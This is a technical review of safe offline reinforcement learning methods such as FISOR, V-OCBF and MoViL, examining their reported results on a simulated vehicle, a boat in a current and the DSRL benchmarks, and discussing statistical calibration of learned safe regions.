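Tayal and colleagues ran their main comparison on a vehicle that moves at a fixed speed and cannot brake. The tightest circle it can drive has a radius of 0.6 units, three times the radius of the obstacle. Its state consists of its heading and its position in a square 2 units wide, with the obstacle at the centre. They generated the dataset by starting 1,500 trajectories at random states and steering at random for 500 steps of 0.01 seconds each. That comes to 750,000 transitions, although they list the dataset size as 75,000 in their settings.

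The experiments compared V-OCBF with plain imitation, FISOR and five other methods. Of these five, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE put a soft constraint on expected cost and use no filter. The other three learn a barrier function from the recordings and use it in the same kind of quadratic program as V-OCBF. NCBF fits its barrier to demonstrations, iDBF treats unfamiliar states and actions as unsafe, and CCBF lowers its barrier where the data are thin. Each method ran for 500 episodes with each of 5 random seeds. The table also includes results from a second task, in which a boat must avoid obstacles in a current.

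| Method | Quadratic-program filter | Safe episodes, vehicle | Reward, vehicle | Safe-set volume, vehicle | Safe episodes, boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | 48.92% | 20.45 | 42.51% | Not reported |
| BEAR-Lag | No | 65.12% | 13.85 | 58.21% | 71.69% |
| COptiDICE | No | 68.91% | 15.33 | 62.32% | 87.88% |
| NCBF | Yes | 92.48% | 44.61 | 81.92% | 88.43% |
| iDBF | Yes | 92.87% | 48.23 | 83.32% | Not reported |
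| CCBF | Yes | 93.56% | 49.66 | 90.94% | Not reported |
| FISOR | No | 95.78% | 52.33 | 90.14% | 85.78% |
| V-OCBF | Yes | 98.28% | 54.93 | 92.57% | 97.56% |

The reward column is a poor measure of how much performance each method gave up for safety. The vehicle earns reward for being near a goal only until it collides, so a controller that survives longer usually earns more.

The gap of 2.5 percentage points between FISOR and V-OCBF, or 12 to 13 episodes in every 500, is probably larger than chance would produce. The spread between seeds was 0.2 points for FISOR and 0.54 for V-OCBF, but it probably leaves out variation from the choice of starting states, because all seeds probably used the same starts. With a fresh draw of 500 starts for each seed, a method that succeeds 65% of the time should vary by about 2 points, but BEAR-Lag's safety rate varied by only 0.24. With 500 starts, the sampling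 error of the difference between FISOR and V-OCBF is at most about 1.1 points.

The vehicle is simple enough for an exact calculation of the feasible region. Suppose it is a distance d short of the obstacle's centre, measured along its heading, and a distance y to one side. Its best escape is to turn as sharply as possible towards that side, which takes it round a circle of radius 0.6. It clears the obstacle if the centre of that circle is at least 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 units from the obstacle's centre. A collision is therefore unavoidable when

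d² + (|y| + 0.6)² < 0.8².

For each heading, these positions cover an area of 0.145. The rear half of the obstacle adds 0.063, for a total of 0.208, or 5.2% of the square. If the starting states were spread evenly over the square and all headings, even a perfect controller would be safe in only 94.8% of episodes.

FISOR and V-OCBF both exceeded this figure, so the test episodes must have started from a safer selection of states. V-OCBF with the true equations of motion was safe in 99.52% of episodes, so at least that share of its starting states must have been feasible. If FISOR had the same starting states, at least 3.7 of the 4.2 percentage points by which it fell short of 100% safety were avoidable.

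Tayal and colleagues report a safe-set volume of 42.51% for plain imitation, which is harder to explain. A policy that imitates random steering should drive almost straight, since left and right turns cancel out, and a vehicle driving straight from evenly spread starts misses this obstacle about 87% of the time. The recordings or the rule for a failed episode may have differed from the description, or the trained policy may have had a strong bias towards the obstacle. The comparison between methods under a shared rule is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

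### What the safe-set volume measures

Tayal and colleagues also report a "safe set volume" for each method, which is the share of starting states from which its controller stayed safe in the simulator. Despite the name, it does not measure the size of the learned region. They drew more than 100,000 starting states evenly from the whole state space and stopped at that number because the share had settled.

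This measures the feasible region of the finished controller, which depends on its policy and any filter as well as on the learned values. The volumes are therefore a second measurement of how often each controller collides, taken from a different set of starting states, and they can't confirm that errors in FISOR's region caused its collisions.

When the starts cover the whole space, the geometry limits the collision-free rate to 94.8%, so each method can be compared with the best possible result. V-OCBF falls short of this limit by 2.2 points, CCBF by 3.9, FISOR by 4.7 and NCBF by 12.9. V-OCBF also led in the 500-episode test, but there FISOR beat CCBF by 2.2 points. That lead is weak evidence that FISOR is the safer controller, because the ranking of the two evidently depends on where the vehicle starts.

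### A boat in a current

In Tayal and colleagues' boat task, the state is the boat's position (x₁, x₂). The boat can move at up to 1 unit per second in any direction, while a current carries it along the x₁ axis at 2 − 0.5x₂² units per second. It has to avoid two round obstacles, each with a radius of 0.4.

The current is the main difficulty because it is often faster than the boat. It flows at 1.875 units per second level with the first obstacle's centre, so the boat can't hold its position there and can only steer to one side. If we treat the current as constant near the obstacle, the boat can turn its course by at most 32 degrees. A boat directly upstream of the obstacle's centre then can't avoid a collision once it is closer than 0.4 × 1.875 = 0.75 units to the centre, so a controller that reacts only when the obstacle is close will fail.

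V-OCBF was safe in 97.56% of episodes and FISOR in 85.78%. The gap, almost 12 points, is nearly five times the gap on the vehicle. If both methods started from the same states, V-OCBF's result shows that at least 11.8 of the 14.2 percentage points of episodes in which FISOR was unsafe were avoidable. COptiDICE, which has neither a feasible region nor a filter, was also safer than FISOR, at 87.88%. Four other offline learners that constrain expected cost were safe in between 54% and 79% of episodes.

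COptiDICE was 27 points behind FISOR on the vehicle but 2 points ahead on the boat, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of these methods. The boat's current is deterministic and depends only on position, so averaging over random outcomes can't explain FISOR's shortfall there. Tayal and colleagues say that drift is particularly difficult for methods that rely on learned models or indirect constraints. But V-OCBF's filter also relies on a learned model, and FISOR learns Q_h from recorded next states, which already include the effect of the current. The safety rates alone don't show whether FISOR placed the boundary too close to the obstacles or its policy failed to respect the boundary.

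### FISOR's region against an independent solution

Wang and Zhang checked the learned region directly against a reference region, which they computed numerically from the equations of motion and kept out of training. The computation used a grid of 91 × 91 positions and 40 headings. Their vehicle is a Dubins car, a model with a fixed speed and limited turning. It follows the same equations as the vehicle in V-OCBF, but with a speed of 1, an obstacle radius of 0.8 and a control step of 0.1 seconds.

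Wang and Zhang trained FISOR and their method, MoViL, on the same 200,000 transitions. Some trajectories started at random positions and others near the obstacle. The steering was either random or at its limits. A third method, FVI, by El-Hajj and colleagues, used the true equations of motion. Wang and Zhang used each method to classify 60,000 test states, taking half of the positions from a ring around the obstacle, where mistakes are most likely.

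Three measures compare the learned region with the reference region. Intersection over union is the number of states in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The false-safe rate is the share of truly infeasible states that the method labels feasible, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of truly feasible states that it labels infeasible. The figures are averages over three training runs.

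| Method | Intersection over union | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI, with known equations | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

FISOR has the least accurate region of the three methods, but all of its measured errors label safe states as unsafe, which is harmless. MoViL has the most accurate region but also the highest rate of false-safe errors, the kind that cause collisions. Ranking the methods by overall accuracy therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by false-safe rate.

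The way FISOR treats random steering can explain the direction of its errors. Suppose the recorded steering u is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and V_h changes roughly in proportion to u. The expectile then gives the same value as a single steering angle e, which satisfies

τ(1 − e)² = (1 − τ)(1 + e)².

For τ = 0.9 the solution is e = 0.5. FISOR therefore learns the feasible region of a car that can steer only half as sharply as the real one. For a car driving straight at the obstacle, the boundary moves from 1.50 to 1.96 units from the obstacle's centre. If all the recorded steering were at the limits, e would be 0.8 and the boundary would be at 1.62 units. The actual data were a mixture, so the expectile alone should put the boundary between 1.62 and 1.96 units, which would class some safe states as unsafe.

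Discounting has the opposite effect to the expectile, but a weak one in this test. With a graded h and γ = 0.99, it would move the same boundary about 0.04 units towards the obstacle, because the latest unavoidable collision is only about ten steps away. The expectile's effect is several times larger, which is consistent with the absence of false-safe errors.

These counts weaken one half of Tayal and colleagues' explanation. If FISOR's region for their vehicle also erred only by marking safe states as unsafe, those errors would have lowered reward but not caused collisions. The collisions would have to come from errors in the action values Q_h, which Wang and Zhang did not check, or from a policy that left the region. But Wang and Zhang's data included extra starts near the obstacle and steering at the limits, so FISOR may have learned a worse region from the less favourable V-OCBF data.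 Wang and Zhang also didn't drive the car with FISOR's policy, so no experiment measures both its region errors and its collisions on the same system.

A correct safe region doesn't guarantee safe driving. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests DeepReach, which trains a neural network to solve the reachability equation from known dynamics. On a Dubins car, DeepReach reached zero false-safe states after 10 to 48 minutes of training for each arrangement of obstacles, but 0.2% to 0.7% of its test drives still ended in a collision. FISOR's failure rate on the V-OCBF vehicle was 4.2%, so if its region had no false-safe states, its policy must have caused far more failures than DeepReach's controller did.

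### The region and the filter changed together

Tayal and colleagues conclude from the vehicle results that filtering is important for safety, but their table shows that a filter is not enough. On the vehicle, FISOR was safe more often than NCBF, iDBF and CCBF, even though they all filter actions with a quadratic program and it does not. On the boat, NCBF was safe more often than FISOR. Depending on the task, a filter with a poor barrier can evidently do worse than a policy that learned to avoid danger during training.

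The four filtered controllers provide the closest to a controlled comparison. All of them filter the actions of an imitation policy, and Tayal and colleagues gave them the same network sizes and the same learned dynamics model. They differ mainly in how they learn the barrier. Replacing NCBF's barrier with V-OCBF's raised the safety rate by 5.8 points on the vehicle and 9.1 on the boat. The gain on the vehicle is more than twice the gap between FISOR and V-OCBF there, so the quality of the learned boundary could account for that whole gap.

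Filtering could also explain it. Adding NCBF's filter to the imitation policy raised the safety rate on the vehicle from 49% to 92%. But FISOR already builds safety into its policy, so a filter would have far fewer mistakes to correct. The gain for imitation doesn't show how many of those it would correct.

Two tests that Tayal and colleagues did not run could separate the two causes by changing one at a time. The simpler one is to use −V_h from FISOR as the barrier in V-OCBF's quadratic program and have the program filter FISOR's actions. This should remove most of FISOR's collisions if its region has only false-unsafe errors, as in Wang and Zhang's test, but many would remain if the region has false-safe errors. The opposite test is to train a FISOR-style policy with V-OCBF's barrier and run it without a filter. Switching off V-OCBF's filter would not be enough, because that leaves the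 imitation policy, which never used the barrier.

Some smaller differences also favour V-OCBF. Its main result on the vehicle uses τ = 0.99, whereas FISOR's standard setting is 0.9. With evenly spread random steering, the same formula for e gives 0.82 at τ = 0.99, so V-OCBF would learn the boundary of a car with 82% of the real steering, while FISOR would learn that of a car with 50%. Tayal and colleagues also gave FISOR's diffusion policy layers of 128 units, half the width that Zheng and colleagues list for FISOR's networks. If FISOR received only its usual two values of h, it also had less information than V-OCBF, which learned from the exact distance to the obstacle. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of V-OCBF's lead, because V-OCBF's safety rate stayed above 96% when Tayal and colleagues varied τ, the network size and the accuracy of the dynamics model. They did not vary FISOR's settings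 in the same way.

### What random steering and three state variables leave out

With random steering, the data include every steering angle near almost every state, so a learned policy is unlikely to reach a situation missing from the recordings. The vehicle tests therefore show little about the effect of poor coverage. Recordings of human drivers would have large gaps, especially close to obstacles. Zheng and colleagues' navigation data are somewhat more realistic, since half of them came from a trained policy.

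Random data make the task harder in another respect. If Tayal and colleagues drew the steering afresh at each step, the heading typically changed by only about 3 degrees in a second, compared with 57 degrees at full steering. Hardly any trajectory would then show a vehicle turning sharply enough to escape, so V-OCBF's recursion would have to assemble the escape from about 70 steps, each from a different trajectory. Its safety rate is therefore good evidence that such recursions can combine steps from different trajectories, at least when there are plenty of them.

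With FISOR's usual violation values, discounting causes false-safe errors only beyond 324 steps, and the horizons in these two tests are too short to reveal them. On V-OCBF's vehicle, no unavoidable collision is much more than 70 steps away. On Wang and Zhang's car the limit is about ten steps, so MoViL's accuracy stopped improving at around the tenth round. Both vehicles are also deterministic, so errors due to chance outcomes cannot arise in these tests.

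With so few variables, a dataset also covers the state space more densely. Wang and Zhang's reference grid has 331,240 points, and their dataset has 200,000 transitions, more than one for every two grid points. At the same resolution, a system with twice as many variables would have about 110 billion grid points. The same dataset would then provide one transition for every 550,000 points, and the network would have to extrapolate almost the entire boundary. Similarly, FISOR's sixteen candidate actions cover a single steering angle closely, but they only sparsely sample the eight joint controls of the simulated ant in V-OCBF's benchmark tests.

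## Comparisons on the standard benchmark tasks

Most published comparisons of safe offline learners use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a public collection of recorded trajectories with matching simulators. Its robots have far more state variables than the small vehicles, so nobody can compute their true feasible regions. Researchers instead score each method by the reward and cost of its trained policy. These scores show how well FISOR performs on harder systems and how it ranks against methods with stricter run-time checks, but they are much less useful for explaining why it fails.

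### The tasks and what "safe" means

DSRL has three families of tasks, each with its own simulator:

- **Safety-Gymnasium.** In some tasks, a simulated car has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. In others, a running, hopping or swimming robot has to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit.
- **Bullet-Safety-Gym.** A ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs along a corridor or circles a track. It incurs costs for leaving the permitted area and, in the corridor, for going too fast.
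- **MetaDrive.** A car drives on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, average or dense traffic, with costs for collisions and for leaving the road.

The datasets contain both safe and unsafe trajectories. The ones Tayal and colleagues used for the speed-limit tasks have between 249,000 and 2.12 million transitions each.

Researchers score a policy on normalised reward and normalised cost. Normalised reward is 0 for the worst trajectory in the dataset and 1 for the best. Normalised cost is the average total cost of an episode divided by a limit, and a policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. Zheng and colleagues set the limit at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families. They describe these limits as stricter than usual.

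A policy classed as safe on the benchmark can still commit violations. In the speed-limit tasks, each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. With a cost limit of 10, a policy with a normalised cost of 0.9 is therefore classed as safe even though it speeds for nine steps in an average episode.

The score also does not show the safety rate, which is the share of episodes without a violation. An average total cost of 2.75 could come from a few episodes with very high costs or from two or three unsafe steps in every episode. A robot that enters one hazard and stays there for fifty steps also scores worse than one that enters five hazards for one step each.

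The usual test is 20 episodes for each of three training runs, or 60 in all. Even a perfect result leaves considerable doubt, because a policy that fails in 4.9% of episodes would complete 60 without a violation about one time in twenty. FISOR's failure rate on V-OCBF's simulated vehicle was 4.2%, so a test of this size could miss a failure rate like that.

### FISOR's original scores

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks, using the same settings throughout. It stayed under the cost limit on every task, which none of the six methods they compared it with did. The table gives the averages for FISOR and for plain imitation of the whole dataset.

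| Family | Tasks | Imitation: reward | Imitation: normalised cost | FISOR: reward | FISOR: normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 9 | 0.35 | 6.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 0.72 | 10.58 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.40 | 3.21 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FISOR greatly reduced cost in every family, but it earned less reward than imitation. On two tasks its reward was slightly below that of the worst recorded trajectory. Zheng and colleagues still say it had the highest returns on most tasks, because they rank only the policies that stay under the cost limit. FISOR came first by that rule on 20 of the 26 tasks, and on seven of those no other method stayed under the limit.

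On some tasks, a soft constraint worked better. On the car's corridor task, COptiDICE had no cost and a reward of 0.92, whereas FISOR had a normalised cost of 0.14 and a reward of 0.73. A useless policy can also have a low cost, since a car that hardly moves seldom crashes. CPQ, a method that treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, had a slightly lower average cost than FISOR on MetaDrive, but its average reward was −0.06.

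FISOR did less well by the stricter standard it was designed for, which allows no violations. Its normalised cost was 0.00 on only seven of the 26 tasks, so it committed violations on at least 19. Its highest normalised costs were 0.89 (nearly 9 per episode) and 0.83, on two car tasks in Safety-Gymnasium.

FISOR had some cost on all nine MetaDrive tasks. Other road users make the outcome of an action uncertain in these tasks. FISOR's Q_h averages over the possible outcomes, so FISOR can accept actions with a small risk of collision. Gaps in the data on rare traffic situations could have the same effect. The scores are consistent with either cause.

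A practical advantage of FISOR is that it needs no cost limit for training. Zheng and colleagues trained the soft-constraint methods with three different limits in three environments and found that most of these methods were highly sensitive to the choice. In some cases a tighter limit even led to a higher final cost. FISOR always aims for zero violations, so researchers use the limit only to score the result.

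### Later scores for FISOR

Wang and Zhang list scores for FISOR on 17 of the same tasks, with a cost limit of 10 on every task. Their figures differ from the original ones on nearly every task, so they must come from separate training runs, either Wang and Zhang's own or another group's. Because FISOR's training doesn't use the limit, we can multiply each normalised cost by its limit and compare the total costs directly.

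Both sets of scores show zero cost for the ball in the corridor and for the ant, ball and drone on the circular track. The rewards differ by at most 0.12 on all but one task. Total cost was lower in the later runs on five tasks and higher on eight, and some of the increases were large.

| Task | Original reward | Later reward | Original total cost | Later total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, corridor | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 7.6 |
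| Drone, corridor | 0.30 | 0.41 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Easy road, sparse traffic | 0.38 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Easy road, average traffic | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Easy road, dense traffic | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

With Wang and Zhang's limit of 10, FISOR fails only on the easy road with dense traffic. With the original limit of 5, it would fail on four of the 17 tasks and be almost exactly at the limit on a fifth. These results therefore only partly support Zheng and colleagues' report of no failures, though FISOR's costs remain far below those of plain imitation.

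Keswani and colleagues also include FISOR, but their averages match Zheng and colleagues' on all 24 tasks that the two papers share, so they are probably copied rather than new evidence. They add two speed-limit tasks that Zheng and colleagues did not report, on which FISOR's normalised cost was 0.55 for the hopping robot and 0.97 for the two-legged walker.

They also give the standard deviation between training runs, which shows that some runs can exceed the limit even when the average does not. With three runs, the highest result must be at least 0.58 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation for the walker was 0.59, so at least one run must have had a normalised cost of 1.3 or more. The same calculation shows that at least one run exceeded the limit on the easier version of the task in which a car drives to a goal. FISOR counts as safe on both tasks because its other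 runs brought the average down.

### V-OCBF on the speed-limit tasks

Tayal and colleagues tested V-OCBF on five of these robots: the hopper, the walker, the swimmer, the ant and the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner). They started each method from 500 randomly chosen states and repeated this with five seeds, a much larger test than the usual 60 episodes. V-OCBF had the lowest violation rate on every task. Tayal and colleagues describe FISOR as competitive but less consistent, and show the comparison in a chart without listing FISOR's figures.

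Elsewhere, the V-OCBF paper lists the method's own cost for three of the robots: the ant, the half-cheetah and the hopper. At the setting chosen for these tasks, the cost was zero for all three. Their rewards are given as raw totals, so we can't compare them with the normalised rewards in the other papers.

FISOR's scores in the other papers fit this description. It had zero cost with the ant, the half-cheetah and the swimmer, but nonzero cost with the hopper and the walker. Each zero is based on only 60 episodes, so Tayal and colleagues could easily have seen some violations on those three tasks too.

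As on the simulated vehicle, V-OCBF probably had more information during training than FISOR. Its safety function is the speed limit minus the robot's current speed, so it is 0.04 for a hopper moving at 0.70 with a limit of 0.74. FISOR's h is −1 for that hopper, the same as for a robot standing still. V-OCBF's lead could therefore come from a better training signal, its quadratic program or both.

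Speed limits are also a fairly easy test of a feasible region. A robot that is going slightly too fast can often slow down within a few steps, so most states that are safe now are probably feasible as well. Keeping a car from hitting a wall or another vehicle depends much more on the estimate of future safety.

V-OCBF's results show that a quadratic-program filter with a learned dynamics model can work on robots with up to eight joint controls. NCBF and iDBF, older barrier methods that Tayal and colleagues also tested, use the same kind of filter, but their performance fell sharply on these larger systems.

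### Newer methods on the same tasks

MoViL and FOCAL, both from 2026, differ from FISOR in the region they learn, the policy they extract or the check they apply to actions. The next table shows their average reward and total cost alongside those of two other recent methods, GSCO and LSPC. GSCO constrains the internal codes of a generative model to keep the policy near the data, and LSPC also encodes safety in such codes.

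| Method | Scores from | Cost limit | Run-time check | Bullet: reward | Bullet: total cost | MetaDrive: reward | MetaDrive: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | Zheng and colleagues | 5 | Lowest Q_h of 16 candidates | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| FISOR | Wang and Zhang | 10 | Lowest Q_h of 16 candidates | 0.43 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 3.8 |
| FOCAL | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | Discards candidates with positive Q_h | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
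| MoViL | Wang and Zhang | 10 | Estimated success of at least 99% | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| GSCO | Wang and Zhang | 10 | None described | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| LSPC | Wang and Zhang | 10 | None described | 0.50 | 8.8 | 0.71 | 10.9 |
| LSPC | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | None described | 0.43 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 6.1 |

MoViL has the best combination of reward and cost. It stayed under the cost limit on all 17 tasks, and its average cost was lower than FISOR's in both task families, whichever set of FISOR scores we use. On MetaDrive it also earned about 50% more reward than FISOR.

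Part of this success comes from MoViL's choice of training data. Its policy imitates only high-reward, low-cost trajectories, whereas the imitation policy in Zheng and colleagues' comparison imitated all trajectories and had an average total cost of about 53 on the Bullet tasks. Without its run-time check, MoViL's cost was close to the limit of 10, so selecting trajectories seems to account for most of the absolute reduction. The check removed most of the remaining cost.

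Wang and Zhang chose task families in which the cost of a transition depends only on the state it leads to, as MoViL's theory requires. They did not test MoViL on Safety-Gymnasium, where FISOR had its highest original costs.

FOCAL stayed under the cost limit on all 26 tasks in Keswani and colleagues' comparison. On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average reward was 0.47 against 0.33 for FISOR, at the same normalised cost of 0.39. It also earned more reward than FISOR on the Bullet tasks, at a slightly higher cost. On MetaDrive, its normalised cost was 0.70 against 0.25 in the original FISOR scores, with no gain in reward. With the later FISOR scores, the two methods have almost the same total cost on MetaDrive, so the apparent difference in cost depends on which FISOR scores are used.

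Some of FOCAL's individual runs also exceeded the cost limit on tasks where its average was below it. In the harder version of the car-to-goal task, its normalised cost averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so three runs can produce those figures only if one had a normalised cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, and the other two had almost none. The same calculation as before shows that at least one run exceeded the limit on each of three other tasks.

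The results for LSPC illustrate what can happen when a method allows cost up to a limit. On MetaDrive, its average total cost was slightly over the limit in both papers, at 10.9 with a limit of 10 in one and 6.1 with a limit of 5 in the other. It also earned more reward there than any other method in the table. This trade could be sensible for a rule that tolerates some violations, but it would be unacceptable for a rule against collisions.

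### A region that includes the cost limit

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, apply the idea of a feasible region to a soft constraint. Their agent carries a budget δ, and the feasible region contains the states from which some policy can keep the expected discounted cost within δ. An action is allowed if its lowest achievable expected cost, Q_C(s, a), is at most δ. The agent can then maximise reward over the allowed actions without a multiplier to balance reward against safety.

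In a deterministic system, the budget after a step with cost c is

δ′ = (δ − c) / γ.

Suppose the budget is 10, the agent commits a violation with a cost of 1, and γ is 0.99. The new budget is 9/0.99, or about 9.09. The remaining 9 is divided by γ because the agent now measures future costs from one step later. When outcomes are random, subtracting the actual costs doesn't enforce the limit on expected cost, so Brahmanage and Kumar track a different quantity.

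They report that the method matched or outperformed leading alternatives on standard offline safety benchmarks while maintaining safety. They also applied it to ship navigation, using historical traffic data. The method's goal in these tests differs from FISOR's, because a positive budget permits violations. With a budget of zero, the region would depend on whether an estimated cost is exactly zero, a test that Zheng and colleagues designed FISOR to avoid.

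The method suits DSRL particularly well because it controls the same kind of quantity that the benchmark measures. FISOR and V-OCBF aim for no violations, but the benchmark does not distinguish between a policy with no violations and one with a single violation in every episode.

### Whether run-time checks make a method safer

Methods with run-time checks are not consistently safer on these tasks. V-OCBF and MoViL are evidence for these checks, since each had the lowest violation rate or average cost in its own paper's comparison. But GSCO, which has no run-time check as Wang and Zhang describe it, also stayed under the limit on all 17 tasks, and its average costs were less than half of FISOR's in the same comparison.

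The results for individual tasks are even more mixed. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, FISOR had zero cost on all four circular-track tasks, whereas MoViL had a small cost on each. Across all 17 tasks, FISOR had zero cost on six and MoViL on five. MoViL's average cost was lower because it avoided the large costs that FISOR had in the corridor and on easy roads. For a hard constraint, FISOR would be the better choice on the circular track, judging by 60 episodes per task.

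Comparing FISOR with FOCAL also shows that it matters how a method uses its safety check to choose an action. If Q_h rates some unsafe actions as safe, FOCAL is more likely to execute them, because it picks the most rewarding candidate that passes the check, whereas FISOR picks the one with the lowest hazard. This could explain some of FOCAL's extra reward and cost on the Bullet tasks, although the two methods also train their policies differently.

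Differences in tuning make the rankings even less certain. Wang and Zhang chose MoViL's threshold for keeping a state by comparing rewards and costs in the simulator, and Tayal and colleagues chose V-OCBF's expectile parameter the same way. Zheng and colleagues also tried several settings for FISOR on one task before fixing them for all 26. A team with only recordings of a real machine couldn't do this without running risky policies. Each group also had more reason to tune its own method than competing methods. Such details can change the results considerably. On the ant's corridor task, LSPC had a reward of 0.94 and a total cost of 14.6 in one paper, and a reward of 0.15 and no cost in the other.

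### What total cost cannot separate

The benchmark scores can't confirm Tayal and colleagues' explanation that FISOR's violations come from errors in the region. A violation adds the same amount to the total cost whether FISOR wrongly classed a state as feasible or its policy generated an action that a correct Q_h would have rejected. Some costs may also be unavoidable, if an episode starts in an infeasible state or another driver causes a collision.

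On the hopping robot task, FISOR had a reward of 0.14 and a total cost of 5.5 per episode. FOCAL had a reward of 0.83 and no recorded cost, even though it learns Q_h in almost the same way as FISOR and has no quadratic program. If the two learned similar safe regions, FISOR's violations on this task came mainly from its policy or from the way it selected actions. But the networks came from separate training runs, and nobody compared the regions. A direct test would give both policies the same trained Q_h, then record its value for every executed action along with any violation that followed.

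## Statistical calibration and other corrections to the estimated region

Running the safest available policy from states inside the estimated region and counting the violations tests the region more directly than total cost does. If too many states fail, moving the boundary inwards can remove them. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing how far to move it. It works with any network because it only compares the network's predictions with observed outcomes.

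### Testing a region and shrinking it

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, describe a corrected region with three numbers. The margin δ sets how far the boundary moves, so a state counts as feasible only if V_h(s) ≤ −δ. The violation probability ε is the largest acceptable share of unsafe states inside the new boundary, and β is the chance that the test gives a misleadingly good result. With confidence 1 − β, a state drawn at random from the corrected region is unsafe with probability at most ε.

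In outline, the procedure is:

1. Draw states independently from the learned region.
2. From each state, run the learned safe policy, which always tries to minimise the hazard.
3. Compare the worst violation on the way with the predicted V_h.
4. Choose a margin δ that excludes most of the states where the prediction was too optimistic.
5. Draw fresh states from the smaller region and count the failures. If there are too many, increase δ and test again. Several attempts have to share the same β between them.

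If the braking car's learned boundary is v²/14 instead of v²/10, the predicted value at 9 metres and 10 m/s is 7.14 − 9 = −1.86. Even full braking gives 10 − 9 = +1, so the prediction is too optimistic by 2.86 metres. At 5 m/s, it is too optimistic by only 0.71 metres.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) turns such differences into a margin. Each state's score is the amount by which the prediction overstated safety, or zero if it didn't. The margin is a high quantile of these scores. With 1,000 states and a permitted error rate α of 1%, it is the 991st smallest score. If the car's test speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 10 m/s, that score is about 2.81 metres. Adding this margin moves the boundary at 10 m/s from 7.14 metres to 9.95, and a car that brakes there hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s instead of 5.3.

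The same margin applies at every speed, though. At 5 m/s the car needs 2.5 metres to stop, but the corrected boundary is at 4.6 metres. Even a stationary car 2 metres from the wall now counts as infeasible. The correction removes nearly all false-safe errors at high speed but creates false-unsafe errors at low speed.

### How many trials a guarantee takes

The calculation is simplest when no trial fails. If the true failure rate were ε, all N independent trials would succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to β and solving for ε gives

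ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

If all N = 1,000 trials are safe and β = 0.001, then ε is 0.69%, so the failure rate is at most about 0.69% with 99.9% confidence. When k trials fail, Tabbara and colleagues describe the probability of safety with the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1), which gives the same bound for k = 0. One failure in the thousand raises the bound to 0.92%.

| Trials, all safe | Largest failure rate, 95% confidence | Largest failure rate, 99.9% confidence |
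|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 10.9% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

The first row matches the size of the usual benchmark test. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra trials, but lowering the failure rate takes many more. Feng and colleagues set ε to 0.1% and β to 10⁻¹⁶, which would take about 36,800 trials without a failure. With β relaxed to 0.001, it would still take 6,900. Halving ε always doubles the number of trials.

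### How much of the region survives

Feng and colleagues measured how much of several learned regions remained after calibration. They compared DeepReach, which learns from the equations of motion, with a version that also learns from examples. A planner generated these examples by simulating many action sequences and keeping the safest.

| System | Verified share of states, DeepReach | Verified share of states, with planner's examples |
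|---|---|---|
| Drone moving vertically | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car, 7 state variables | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor, 13 state variables | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber system, 40 state variables | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The true region for the drone covers 26.2% of the states, so the better estimate kept 94% of it. DeepReach's original region was far too large, and calibration discarded all of it. Calibration can remove states from an estimated region but can't locate the correct boundary.

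A more cautious estimate can produce a larger verified region. In the last training stage, Feng and colleagues multiply the penalty for false-safe errors by 100. Without that stage, the verified share for the racing car fell from 76.1% to 66.5%, presumably because more false-safe errors required a larger margin. For the drone and the quadrotor, the stage changed the verified share by at most half a percentage point.

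FISOR's usual violation values would make this kind of correction awkward. With h at −1 or 25, the lowest possible V_h is −1, so any margin above 1 empties the region. If a state has a predicted value of −1 but the safe policy crashes within 324 steps, the achieved value is more than 1 above the prediction. If more than a share α of the tested states fail in this way, Tabbara and colleagues' rule gives a margin above 1, which leaves no states in the region. A smaller margin could help only if the failing states had noticeably higher estimates than the others. The graded safety function in V-OCBF would let a margin distinguish between states more finely.

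### What the guarantee does not cover

The bound applies to a state drawn uniformly at random from the region, not to any particular state in it. In the car example, the unsafe states that remain after the correction are a tiny share of the region, and all of them lie close to the boundary and have speeds above 9.9 m/s. But a policy that drives at 10 m/s until it reaches the boundary will enter them on every run. A correct bound can therefore be a poor guide to the safety of the states that a reward-seeking policy visits.

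The bound also depends on the policy used in the trials. Running the safe policy from a given state shows whether that policy could take over successfully, but not whether FISOR's own policy would stay safe from there. A failure doesn't prove that the state is infeasible, since a better policy might have stayed safe.

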